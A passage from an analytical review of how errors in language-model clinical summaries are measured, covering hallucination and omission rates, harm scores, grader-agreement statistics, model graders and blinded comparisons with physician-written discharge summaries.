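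Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47 percent) contained a hallucination, and 84 of those (44 percent) were major. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45 percent) were wrongly missing from the notes, and 286 of those (17 percent) were major. The hallucinations include 56 negations of something established in the consultation. Under the definitions above, these are inaccuracies rather than fabrications, and without them the fabrication rate would be about 1.0 percent.

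The overall error rates average results from good and bad prompts. In one experiment, the model first broke the transcript into single facts and then wrote the note from those facts. This produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of all those found in the 450 notes, whereas an earlier prompt without that step produced nine. In the experiments that formatted notes for record software, revised instructions cut major omissions from 61 to none and minor ones from 130 to 54. The model was the same throughout, so the error rates depend on the prompt as well as the model.

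Asgari and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that careful prompting can bring errors below human rates. They tuned the prompts on the same kind of mock consultations they used to measure the improvement, and the best of many attempts on 25 transcripts will look better than it would on new ones. Their human figures, one error and four omissions per note, come from an earlier study. The notes their own clinicians wrote for comparison had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting prompts.

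### Errors per sentence and errors per document

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites fabrication rates from 1.47 to 61.6 percent. The lowest matches Asgari and colleagues' rate, which is a share of sentences, while Williams and colleagues' 42 percent is a share of summaries. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a 2026 review of 21 sources, did not combine their results statistically, in part because the sources defined hallucination differently.

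Even a low rate per sentence can put fabrications in many documents. Suppose each sentence has a 1.47 percent chance of containing a fabrication, and errors are independent of one another. The chance that a 30-sentence summary contains none is 0.9853³⁰, or 0.64, so 36 percent of such summaries would contain at least one. In practice, errors aren't independent. A model that misunderstands the diagnosis may get several sentences wrong, and a bad prompt affects a whole batch of notes. When errors cluster, the same number of errors falls on fewer documents.

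The two studies are easier to compare by errors per document. Asgari and colleagues' notes averaged 29 sentences and 0.42 hallucinations each, counting inaccuracies such as negations. GPT-4's emergency summaries averaged 0.58 fabrications and inaccuracies each. The headline rates of 1.5 percent and 42 percent therefore correspond to fairly similar numbers of false statements per document.

The choice of denominator also distorts the comparison between error types. Asgari and colleagues divide hallucinations by the number of sentences in the note, but omissions by the number in the transcript, which is almost four times as long and includes much that no note would need. Omissions look a bit more than twice as common by percentage, but the average note had 3.8 omissions and 0.42 hallucinations, a ratio of nine to one. Omissions were also the larger source of major errors, with 0.64 per note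 compared with 0.19 for hallucinations, even though, as Asgari and colleagues stress, a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major.

Other studies divide the number of errors by the number of facts. This helps with long sentences, which might contain one wrong dose and five correct details, but the rate depends on how finely someone splits the text. *MedFactEval* cites an experiment in which some language models extracted up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. If one model finds 60 facts in a summary and another finds 156, the same seven errors give a rate of 12 percent with the first model and 4 percent with the second.

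### A summarizing tool inside the hospital record

In August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues released a preprint on a tool already in use at Mount Sinai, a seven-hospital health system. The tool is part of Epic's record software. AMIA's *From Flood to Focus* (2026), a conference abstract about its use at another health system, describes it as a way to speed up reviewing a patient's chart. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the preprint covers 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters.

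The 12 percent in that title is the share of facts that an automated detector flagged as hallucinations. The detector split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 short statements and flagged 11.79 percent of them, an average of about seven out of 60 per summary. That is many times the number of errors per document in the two earlier studies. The finer unit cannot explain the gap, because it already allows for the number of statements. The source material may explain some of it, since a tool that works from a real hospital chart has to deal with many notes, while the models in the earlier studies each received one note or one conversation.

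The detector may also explain some of this. The researchers developed it on 30 summaries and compared it with physicians' judgments on only five, which contained 295 statements. It agreed with the physicians on 96.95 percent of them, but when about 12 percent of statements are false, a detector that never flagged anything would agree on about 88 percent. If the same pattern held in the larger set, the true rate would be about 9 percent if all nine disagreements were false alarms, and about 15 percent if all nine were missed errors. Either rate would be high for a tool that clinicians already use, but Yesil Science goes too far in treating every flagged statement as fabricated.

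On average, the tool used 5.8 percent of the notes available for a patient, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. The figure is a reason to look for omissions, but it doesn't measure them. Hospital notes repeat each other, and the latest progress note may restate much of the earlier ones, so a good summary could draw on a few well-chosen notes. But a summary based on so few notes could also miss Mrs. Doyle's nodule if only the radiology report mentioned it. To measure omissions, someone would have to list the important facts in the unused notes and check how many are missing from the summaries.

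The tool's output also varied from one run to the next. Of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, only 37.9 percent had the same meaning. Williams and colleagues and Asgari and colleagues had both reduced such variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness in its choice of words, to zero. With a tool that varies this much, a physician who has checked one summary has to check the next one as well, even if the chart has not changed.

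### Potential harm scores

A wrong date and a wrong diagnosis each count as one error, so many researchers also rate how much harm each error could cause. Williams and colleagues adapted a scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. A score of 0 means no potential for harm, 1 distress or inconvenience, 2 additional treatment, 3 temporary harm, 4 permanent harm, 5 lifelong injury or disfigurement, 6 severe permanent harm and 7 death. One senior emergency physician scored all 122 errors in the GPT-4 summaries, and the mean score was 0.57.

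This average is only partly reassuring, because three errors scored 4 or higher. The worst, at 6, attributed a patient's vertigo to a stroke when the actual diagnosis was migraine. It occurred when the model filled in a blank left by the removal of identifying details. The other two errors scored 4. In one, the summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke response, and in the other, it left out an eye pressure measurement. Excluding that first error leaves two with potential for permanent harm in 100 visits. With so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 percent.

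The mean score per error can also improve while the text gets worse. A summary with one error that scores 4 has a mean of 4, but adding nine trivial errors that each score 0 lowers the mean to 0.4. Averaging also treats the step from no harm to inconvenience as equal to the step from severe permanent harm to death. The number of errors at each level and the worst error in each document are more useful than the mean. Some blinded comparisons of physicians' and models' summaries rate both the whole text and each error on this scale.

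The scale covers severity only. To combine severity with likelihood, Asgari and colleagues borrowed a method from medical device certification. A table assigns each hazard a risk level based on both, so a rare but deadly error can get as much attention as a frequent but minor one. Severity runs from minor to catastrophic and depends partly on how many people the hazard could affect, so one patient's death is "major" and several deaths are "catastrophic." Likelihood runs from very low, for errors in fewer than 1 percent of notes, to very high, for errors in more than 90 percent.

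Twenty-five notes are too few to measure rates at the lower end of that range. One error in 25 notes is already 4 percent, so a hazard can fall in the lowest category only if none of the notes contain it. That is weak evidence, because an error that occurs in 11 percent of notes would be absent from a sample of 25 about one time in 20. The experiment with no major omissions therefore cannot show that major omissions are rare.

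The larger weakness is that likelihood here means how often the error appears in the text. The expected harm to patients depends on more than that:

Expected harm = chance of the error × chance that nobody catches it × chance that it then hurts the patient × severity of the injury

Reviewers can count errors and estimate their severity, but the two factors in the middle depend on what happens afterward, which neither study could observe. The mock consultations had no real patients, and the emergency visits were over before GPT-4 summarized them. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 medical summarization studies, only one of which analyzed risks to patient safety.

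Physicians may not catch most errors. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a pilot in which residents edited generated summaries less than physician-written ones, even though senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the generated ones. Whether an uncaught error does harm depends on the rest of the system. If Mrs. Doyle's summary omits the pending blood culture and the result is positive, the omission may do no harm if the laboratory phones her family doctor. If nobody calls, she could go untreated for a serious infection.

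## Agreement between graders, human and automated

One senior physician assigned all 122 harm scores in the emergency department study, so the average might have been different with another physician. Rater agreement is the degree to which independent graders give the same score. It matters even more when a language model does the grading, because researchers usually justify using a model by showing that its scores match clinicians' scores.

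### Rating scales for notes and summaries

Before language models, researchers rated clinicians' notes with the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). As *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* explains, a reviewer judges whether a note is up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and consistent. Each item gets 1 to 5 points, for a total between 9 and 45.

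Some PDQI-9 items are hard to apply. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* dropped the item "useful" when rating primary care notes because the researchers found its definition ambiguous. The scale also works better in some settings than in others. *Beyond Time Saved* cites an emergency medicine study in which PDQI-9 did not adequately distinguish better notes from worse ones.

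*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents PDSQI-9, a successor for generated summaries. A panel of nine physicians, software developers and data specialists removed "up to date" and "consistent" because they thought other items covered them, and added items on citations and stigmatizing language. The last column of the table gives the agreement among five physicians as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

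| Item | What the reviewer judges | In PDQI-9? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Free of incorrect information | Yes | 0.39 |
| Thorough | Covers all pertinent patient issues | Yes | 0.42 |
| Useful | Relevant, with valuable information or analysis | Yes | 0.35 |
| Organized | Structured so that the reader can follow the clinical course | Yes | 0.40 |
| Comprehensible | Clear and unambiguous | Yes | 0.15 |
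| Succinct | Brief, without repetition | Yes | 0.66 |
| Synthesized | Reflects an understanding of the patient's status and helps in planning care | Yes | 0.31 |
| Cited | Has appropriate citations to the notes | No | 0.77 |
| Stigmatizing | Free of stigmatizing language (yes or no) | No | Not given |

The physicians agreed most on citations and brevity, which a reader can check almost mechanically, and much less on accuracy and thoroughness, the items meant to detect fabrications and omissions.

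To validate the scale, the researchers generated summaries for 200 patients from notes on three to five earlier visits. GPT-4o wrote half, and two smaller models wrote the rest. Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations, with junior physicians taking about 11 minutes per evaluation. Their scores clearly separated the best summaries from the worst. But the researchers had told the smaller models to make mistakes, and physicians agree more easily when some texts are obviously bad. Agreement would probably be lower on ordinary drafts of similar quality.

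### Cohen's kappa

Two graders will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the graders would agree if each kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when the graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, report two results that look alike until one corrects for chance. Two physicians scored the answers of OpenAI's o1-preview to difficult published cases. They agreed on the quality of its list of diagnoses in 120 of 143 cases (84 percent), and kappa was 0.66. They agreed on its choice of the next test in 113 of 130 cases (87 percent), but kappa was only 0.26. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

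chance agreement = (observed agreement − κ) / (1 − κ)

- For the diagnoses: (0.839 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.53
- For the tests: (0.869 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) = 0.82

Both results are approximate. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024, preprint) reports weighted kappas, so scores one step apart count as partial agreement.

Chance agreement on the tests was high because almost every answer got the top score. Two graders who each gave the top score to a random 90 percent of answers would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The low kappa therefore means that the physicians agreed poorly on which answers were weak, not that they disagreed often. They originally disagreed on 17 answers, and after discussion they scored 17 below the top.

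### Gwet's coefficient

Gwet's coefficient uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently, so that lopsided scores don't pull the result down. If q is the number of possible scores and p is the share of ratings that received a given score, then:

chance agreement = (sum of p × (1 − p) over all scores) / (q − 1)

In the test-selection example, 87.5 percent of the final scores were the top score, 11 percent the middle one and 1.5 percent the lowest. With Gwet's method, chance agreement is 0.11 instead of 0.82, and the coefficient is about 0.85. The same 17 disagreements give 0.26 or 0.85, depending on the measure.

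Gwet's coefficient describes reasonably well how often the physicians gave the same score. Kappa is more informative about safety, because a grader's main job is to find the few bad answers. When nearly all texts score well, a high Gwet's coefficient alone is poor evidence that graders can find the bad ones.

### The intraclass correlation

For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects differences between the texts rather than between the graders. A common version is:

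ICC = (MS_texts − MS_error) / MS_texts

MS_texts measures how much the texts' average scores differ. MS_error measures the variation that remains after allowing for those averages and for how strict each grader is. A grader who always scores one point lower than the others therefore doesn't reduce this version of the ICC.

This version also describes the average of several graders, which is more reliable than one grader's score. For k graders, the conversion is:

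ICC for one grader = ICC / (k − (k − 1) × ICC)

The PDSQI-9 validation reports an overall ICC of 0.867 for five physicians. The Spearman-Brown formula gives an ICC of 0.57 for one physician, almost the same as the overall Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575. Reliability in a study with one reviewer per summary should therefore be about 0.57.

Even the pooled figure of 0.575 probably overstates agreement on most single items, since the alphas in the table average only 0.43. Pooling raises the figure because physicians gave almost every summary high marks for comprehensibility and lower marks for organization. This shared pattern counts as agreement but has little to do with telling summaries apart.

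### Date errors in the cardiac-surgery study

Graders can agree and still be wrong. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 surgeons rate 10 generated hospital course summaries from 1 to 5, with the physician's version alongside. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote the summaries from records that software had condensed into a timeline. The surgeons knew which text was generated.

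Of the 150 ratings for correctness, 17 were 1s and 18 were 2s. Most of these low ratings (14 of the 17 and 12 of the 18) were for cases where the generated text seemed to give the wrong postoperative day, the number of days since surgery. Gao and colleagues compared both versions with the dates in the hospital's data. All 10 generated texts matched the data, but four of the 10 physician-written ones did not. The surgeons had apparently trusted the physician's version and marked the generated text down for contradicting it.

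This check cannot rule out errors in the hospital's dates, because the model worked from the same data. But the model correctly reported the dates it received, so the apparent errors were not fabrications or inaccuracies. In a wider automated check, 288 of 4,538 physician-written hospital courses (6.35 percent) had possible inconsistencies of the same kind.

Correctness also had the highest ICC of the five qualities the surgeons rated, at 0.77. The mistake may have contributed to this, because the ICC rises when many surgeons mark down the same few texts. The 0.77 is also for the average of 15 surgeons' ratings. For a single surgeon's ratings the ICC is 0.18, and that estimate is uncertain because there were only 10 texts.

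### How a model grader works

Researchers who set up a model grader have to choose a rubric, a prompt, the evidence to supply and a way to combine scores.

The grader in *AgenticSum* (2026) rates hallucination, factual consistency, completeness and coherence from 1 to 5. A 5 is the worst score for hallucination but the best for the other three, so anyone averaging the four must first reverse the hallucination score. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses the PDSQI-9 rubric. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau and colleagues) uses a narrower rubric of three key facts per patient, which senior physicians picked from the original discharge summary.

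An automated grader's prompt explains how to apply the rubric. *AgenticSum*'s prompt forbids outside medical knowledge and plausible inference, so sensible advice that isn't in the notes should count against a summary. The prompt that worked best for Croxford and colleagues also contained five examples.

A grader can find only the errors that its evidence reveals. If it is given only Mrs. Doyle's generated summary and the physician's version, and neither mentions the nodule, it cannot detect the omission. Croxford and colleagues, like *AgenticSum*, therefore give the grader the source notes. VeriFact, built by Chung and colleagues, splits a text into single claims and searches the patient's record for passages relevant to each one. This works for records too long to fit in a prompt, but the search can return an outdated note, such as the one that still lists ibuprofen.

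Finally, researchers combine several scores to reduce random error. MedHELM averages nine ratings from three models, MedFactEval takes a majority vote of ten models, and Croxford and colleagues take the median of seven runs of one model. Croxford and colleagues also tested groups of models that discussed a summary and settled on a score, but the best group agreed less well with physicians than a single model, OpenAI's o3-mini, did (ICC 0.77 compared with 0.82). In one example, the single o3-mini identified an event out of order and gave a 3 for organization, matching the physicians' median. In the group, two copies of o3-mini each gave a 5, and a third adopted that score.

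### How closely model graders match clinicians

In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, Bedi and colleagues had 20 clinicians rate 56 generated texts from two benchmarks. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.47 between MedHELM's three-model jury and the clinicians, and averaged 0.43 between pairs of clinicians. They conclude that the jury agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with each other.

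That comparison favors the jury because it measures the jury against the average of at least two clinicians, but each clinician against only one other. An average contains less random error, so it is easier to match. If each rating reflects the text's real quality plus the grader's own random error, and two clinicians have an ICC of 0.43 with each other, a third clinician of the same ability would have an ICC of about 0.50 with their average. The jury's ICC of 0.47 is slightly worse than that, although 56 texts are too few to tell 0.47 from 0.50.

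VeriFact's results need the same caution because the researchers compared its verdicts with a clinician consensus from which they had removed much of the individual clinicians' error. Its best version agreed with that consensus on 92.7 percent of claims, while the clinicians who agreed most closely with each other did so on 88.5 percent.

MedFactEval has a better human comparison because it measures both its LLM jury and single physicians against a panel. Seven physicians checked 60 generated summaries of 30 hospital stays for key facts. On summaries written with GPT-4o, the jury's kappa with the panel's majority vote was 0.81, while a single physician's kappa with the majority of the other six averaged 0.67. The jury's agreement was 15 points higher (95 percent confidence interval −1 to 29), which made it noninferior to a single physician under the 10-point margin.

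The result for summaries written with DeepSeek-R1 is weaker than Grolleau and colleagues suggest. The jury's advantage was 2 points, with an interval from −11 to 15, so a shortfall larger than the margin remains possible. Grolleau and colleagues report a P value below 0.001 from a one-sided test, which is less strict, but an interval that wide implies a P value of about 0.04, which would barely pass.

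Even the stronger result covers only whether the key facts are present. The validation against seven physicians did not cover a separate check for contradictions of those facts. In one case, that check flagged a summary that described a switch between two blood thinners, fondaparinux and apixaban, as simply starting apixaban.

Croxford and colleagues had o3-mini score 40 of the PDSQI-9 summaries. Its ICC with the physicians was 0.818, Gwet's coefficient was 0.826, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.677. The ICC compares the median score from seven physicians with the median from seven model runs, so it doesn't show how well one run matches one physician. On another task, listing a patient's active problems, the ICC was 0.71.

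### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. For each one, physicians wrote a rubric listing what a good reply should contain and avoid, with positive or negative points for each criterion. GPT-4.1 grades each reply against the rubric, and the score is the net points divided by the maximum possible.

Suppose Mrs. Doyle asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her knee. A rubric might give 8 points for warning her against it, 4 for suggesting a safer painkiller and 4 for listing signs of bleeding, and subtract 8 for recommending ibuprofen. A reply that recommended ibuprofen but met the two 4-point criteria would score 0 out of 16.

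The grader's task is also easier to check, because "Does the reply list signs of bleeding?" depends less on personal judgment than "How complete is the reply?" But the scores depend on what physicians chose to reward. Bedi and colleagues argue that the rubrics give higher scores to exhaustive, cautious answers, which may not suit a clinician who wants a short draft. When the benchmark was released, OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 60 percent. That model is now well out of date, and a high score would not show that a model can summarize a hospital record.

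### Can a model grader replace clinicians?

Researchers who want to replace clinicians with model graders argue that there is no better standard for a clinical summary than clinicians' judgment, and that studies already treat qualified clinicians as interchangeable. They reason that if a model disagrees with clinicians no more than clinicians disagree with each other, replacing a clinician with the model should leave a study's results much the same. The savings would be large, since o3-mini evaluated a summary in 22 seconds for about 5 cents, while a physician took about 10 minutes.

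When Croxford and colleagues substituted o3-mini for one of the human graders, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) did not change significantly. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the model can replace a human grader, because one grader among several has limited influence on the ICC and a test on 40 summaries could miss a real difference.

#### Low agreement between clinicians

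The less clinicians agree with each other, the easier it is for a model to match their agreement. In MedHELM, the ICC between clinicians was only 0.43. BERTScore, a word-similarity measure that can miss a "not," had a slightly higher ICC with the clinicians, 0.44. If exceeding the agreement between clinicians were enough to justify replacing them with a model, it would also justify replacing them with BERTScore.

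An automated grader's agreement with clinicians is more convincing when the clinicians agree well with each other, and narrow questions help them do so. In MedFactEval, single physicians checking for specific facts had a kappa of 0.67 with their colleagues, although a kappa and an ICC are not directly comparable. A panel's verdict is also a better standard than one clinician's opinion, provided that researchers compare individual clinicians with the panel too.

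#### Shared blind spots

A majority vote among graders corrects errors only if the graders make them on different texts. If three graders are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If they all fail on the same texts, the majority is still right only 80 percent of the time. Language models learn from similar text, so models used as graders are likely to share some errors.

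Bedi and colleagues tested seven combinations of graders and found that their scores correlated above 0.85 on average. On 12 of 13 datasets, every combination ranked the same models best and worst. The rankings therefore don't depend much on which graders are used. But the combinations share some graders, and graders that miss the same errors would also produce stable rankings.

Clinicians can also make the same mistakes as one another, as the cardiac surgeons' ratings showed. A model grader that treats the physician's version as correct could repeat the surgeons' mistake about the dates, and the two would then agree closely even though both were wrong. Researchers can guard against this by having someone check differences between the two versions against the source record, instead of counting them all as errors in the generated text.

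#### Preference for a model's own style

Earlier research found that language models tend to favor their own text. This could bias MedHELM's scores, because its three graders, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, were also among the nine models tested. But DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, which were not graders, scored highest for clinical notes, so any favoritism was not strong enough to put a grader's own model first. It could still have affected closer comparisons.

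Croxford and colleagues looked for bias in models grading their own text and found none. GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B agreed with physicians about equally well whichever model had written the summary. On GPT-4o's own summaries, GPT-4o scored at least one point lower than Mixtral on 55 percent of the ratings. This difference doesn't rule out the bias, since Mixtral may give higher scores to all summaries. A better test would check whether each grader's scores exceed the physicians' scores by more on its own text than on other models' text.

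#### Rare, dangerous errors

Agreement statistics mostly reflect common differences in quality, so a grader can score well and still miss the most serious errors. In the emergency department study, errors with potential for permanent harm occurred about twice per 100 GPT-4 summaries. At that rate, a sample the size of MedHELM's validation set (56 texts) would contain about one such error and have a one-in-three chance of containing none. The jury's ICC of 0.47 therefore gives almost no information about whether it would catch a dangerous error.

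Agreement can also be lowest where mistakes are especially risky. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* reports that models reproduced clinicians' ratings well overall but less well on medication changes. The researchers suggest that few examples of some scores, varied writing styles and disagreement among the more than 20 reviewers all contributed to the weaker agreement. A hospital that looked only at overall agreement could overestimate the grader's reliability on medication changes.

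Researchers can directly measure how often a grader misses errors by inserting known errors into otherwise good summaries, such as a stopped drug listed as current, and counting how many the grader catches. If it caught all of 60 inserted errors, its true miss rate for errors of that kind would probably be below 5 percent. Researchers would also need to count false alarms on unaltered summaries, because a grader that flagged everything would also catch every inserted error.

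## Blinded comparisons of generated and physician-written summaries

*Adapted large language models can outperform medical experts in clinical text summarization* (Van Veen and colleagues, 2024) compared summaries by models and medical experts of texts such as radiology reports, progress notes and conversations between doctors and patients. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers in that study rated the models' summaries as equivalent or superior to the experts' in 81 percent of cases.

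A whole hospital stay is harder to summarize than a single report, but similar claims now circulate about discharge documents. Spangler (November 2026) covered a Stony Brook University study in *Newsday* under a headline that began "AI beats doctors." In blinded studies, generated summaries have ranged from slightly worse than physicians' to much better, partly because the teams set up their comparisons differently.

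### Similar quality, more errors: the San Francisco study

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a separate project from the emergency department study, used a random sample of 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). GPT-4 Turbo received the notes from each stay, except those about the discharge, and wrote the narrative part of the summary, which covers the presenting illness and the hospital course.

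Twenty-two senior physicians compared these narratives with the originals without knowing which was which. For each stay, two hospitalists (physicians who care for inpatients) independently checked both texts for errors against the notes. They also rated quality, as did two physicians from primary care or nursing facilities, who normally receive such summaries.

| Average per narrative | Generated | Physician-written |
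|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Comprehensiveness (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Concision (1–5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Fabrications | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm of the whole text (0–7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The differences in overall quality and fabrications could easily be due to chance, and reviewers had no clear preference for either kind of text. The researchers tested for a difference rather than for noninferiority, but their P value of 0.21 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.26 points in the physicians' favor to 0.06 in the model's, so a large gap in overall quality is unlikely. However, the generated narratives had 60 percent more errors and twice as many omissions as the physicians' narratives.

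The generated and physician-written summaries had similar numbers of fabrications, but the fabrications may differ in kind. The researchers suggest that some of the physicians' apparent fabrications were facts missing from the notes, though they acknowledge that some physicians may have misremembered the hospital stay.

The average potential harm per error was almost identical, at 1.35 for the model and 1.34 for the physicians. But the model made more errors, and multiplying by the error counts gives about 3.9 points of potential harm per generated narrative and 2.4 per physician-written one. Reviewers also scored potential harm for each text as a whole, and the generated narratives averaged half a point higher. The researchers argue that this gap may matter little in practice because both averages are below 1, the score for distress or inconvenience.

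That is a fair point about the typical narrative, but there were too few dangerous errors to show whether generated or physician-written narratives are safer. Six errors in the generated texts and five in the physicians' scored 4 or higher, meaning potential for permanent harm. All but one of these 11 errors were omissions. The researchers recommend using generated narratives only after a physician has reviewed them, and these results suggest that the reviewer should look mainly for missing information.

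### Equal totals, less trust: the Dutch study

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of hospital courses for patients discharged from 16 departments of the academic hospital in Groningen during one week of April 2025. In each pair, a physician wrote one text and Epic's drafting tool, running GPT-4o, wrote the other. Two of eight clinicians, blinded to the source, scored each text from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness, and said whether they would trust it for routine clinical use.

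The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the physicians' texts and the generated ones. The physicians' texts scored higher for completeness (median 5.0 compared with 4.5), the generated texts scored higher for conciseness by the same margin, and correctness did not clearly differ. Because the total is the sum of these three scores, a text can offset missing information by being concise.

The answers about trust were less even:

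| Reviewers' verdict | Generated | Physician-written |
|---|---|---|
| Both trusted the text | 249 (85.3%) | 279 (95.5%) |
| Only one trusted it | 34 (11.6%) | 13 (4.5%) |
| Neither trusted it | 9 (3.1%) | 0 |

In individual verdicts, reviewers refused to trust generated texts four times as often as physicians' texts (52 times out of 584, versus 13).

Medians can be equal despite such a gap because a median does not depend on how bad the worst texts are. If 90 of 100 summaries score 14 and the other ten score 3, the median is still 14. In Groningen, 20 generated texts (6.8 percent) scored 2 or lower for completeness. Ten of these lacked the clinical course, which the tool was supposed to describe, and nine lacked the management plan. Typical scores were also close to the scale's maximum, which Mehri and colleagues acknowledge could hide smaller differences.

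They describe the gap in trust as modest and suggest that reviewers may have recognized the model's style and been wary of a tool they had never used. This could explain some of the split verdicts, but it is a poor explanation where the texts lack a clinical course or a plan.

The comparison also leaves out six hospital stays for which the tool produced no usable summary. A missing draft is less dangerous than a misleading one because the physician will notice it, but it saves no time. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool should therefore count these failures too.

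### Higher approval: the London study

*Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries*, by Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues at Imperial College London (*JAMA Network Open*, November 2026), reports the most favorable result. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, says the sample included 645 summaries by GPT-4o mini and 649 by clinicians, from five hospitals. The doctors reviewed past stays, and nobody used the generated summaries in patients' care, although Yesil calls the study a "trial" in the title.

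Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries judged the texts without knowing whether a clinician or a model had written them. Imperial College London reports that the doctors would have signed 92 percent of the generated summaries with at most minor changes, compared with 70 percent of the clinicians' summaries. The 22-percentage-point difference easily met the team's prespecified noninferiority margin.

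The generated summaries also did better on potential harm. According to Yesil, 26.2 percent of them scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1 percent of the clinicians' summaries. For requested actions and plans after discharge, the figures were 26.8 and 51.5 percent.

Approved drafts were not necessarily safe to send. Only 8 percent of the generated summaries were not approved, so even if all of those had high harm scores, at least 18 percent of the generated summaries had both approval and a high harm score. A summary can have both because a small edit can prevent a serious injury. For example, adding "stop ibuprofen" to Mrs. Doyle's summary takes two words. The 92 percent approval rate therefore describes drafts that a doctor will still correct, as the Imperial team intends.

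#### Different patients in each group

Reviewers in San Francisco and Groningen compared two summaries of the same stay. The London team used an unpaired design, with generated and clinician-written summaries from different stays, so one group's summaries could look worse only because its patients were more complicated.

A moderate imbalance in the share of simple stays between the groups might inflate the model's lead but would be unlikely to create all of it. If doctors approved 90 percent of summaries for simple stays and 50 percent for complicated ones, whoever wrote them, approval would be 82 percent in a group with 80 percent simple stays and 74 percent in a group with 60 percent. That is a gap of 8 points with no difference in the writing. At the same approval rates, a gap of 22 points would require the shares of simple stays to differ by 55 points.

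An unpaired design has the advantage that a reviewer who sees only one version cannot mark it down merely because the other mentions something extra. The reviewer also has less opportunity to learn how the two kinds of text differ.

#### The earlier development study

The 1,294-stay study is easy to confuse with a smaller one from the same group. The smaller study, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026), published in *JMIR AI*, describes a GPT-4 prompt that the team developed on 43 stays and tested on nine others. Imperial College London's project page adds to the confusion by naming *JMIR AI* as the journal that published the larger study.

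The four junior doctors who helped design the prompt also judged the results. They would have signed eight of the nine test summaries, five of them only after minor changes. With nine cases, the true share could be anywhere from 57 to 98 percent. The study shows that the method was worth testing further, but offers no evidence that it matches physicians, because the doctors did not rate any physician-written summaries.

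### How good the physicians' summaries were

The London result depends as much on the clinicians' summaries as on the model's. Although the clinicians' summaries were the hospitals' own, 30 percent of them needed more than minor changes before reviewers would have signed them. In Groningen, by contrast, reviewers trusted almost all the physicians' texts.

| Favorable individual verdicts | Generated | Physician-written |
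|---|---|---|
| Groningen: would trust the text | 91% | 98% |
| London: would sign with minor or no changes | 92% | 70% |

The questions and documents differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the generated texts did about equally well in both studies, while the physicians' results differed by 28 points. The London study used the smaller, cheaper version of the Groningen model, so a stronger model is unlikely to explain London's lead. A better prompt, which the London team designed with clinicians, may have helped. But much of the difference between the studies probably comes from the human texts or from how strictly reviewers judged them.

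There is a good argument for comparing a model's summaries with routine ones, even weak ones, because a hospital has to choose between the summaries it sends now and those it could send with the tool. Perfect summaries aren't an option. If busy doctors leave out follow-up plans and a model includes them, patients may benefit even though the model also makes mistakes.

However, a generated summary can be better than a weak physician-written one and still not be good enough. The London reviewers rated about one in four generated summaries as having a high potential for harm. It therefore helps to know how many summaries in each group fail a fixed standard, as well as which group does better. A hospital could also improve its physicians' summaries in other ways, such as giving them a better template or more time to write, and none of these studies compares the model with those changes. A hospital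 whose physicians already write careful summaries shouldn't expect the improvement reported from London.

### What reviewers could check

Reviewers' judgments of correctness depend on what they can check a summary against. The San Francisco hospitalists had all the notes from the stay and found nearly three errors per generated narrative and nearly two per physician-written one. The Groningen reviewers had only the two summaries and gave both kinds a median correctness score of 5 out of 5.

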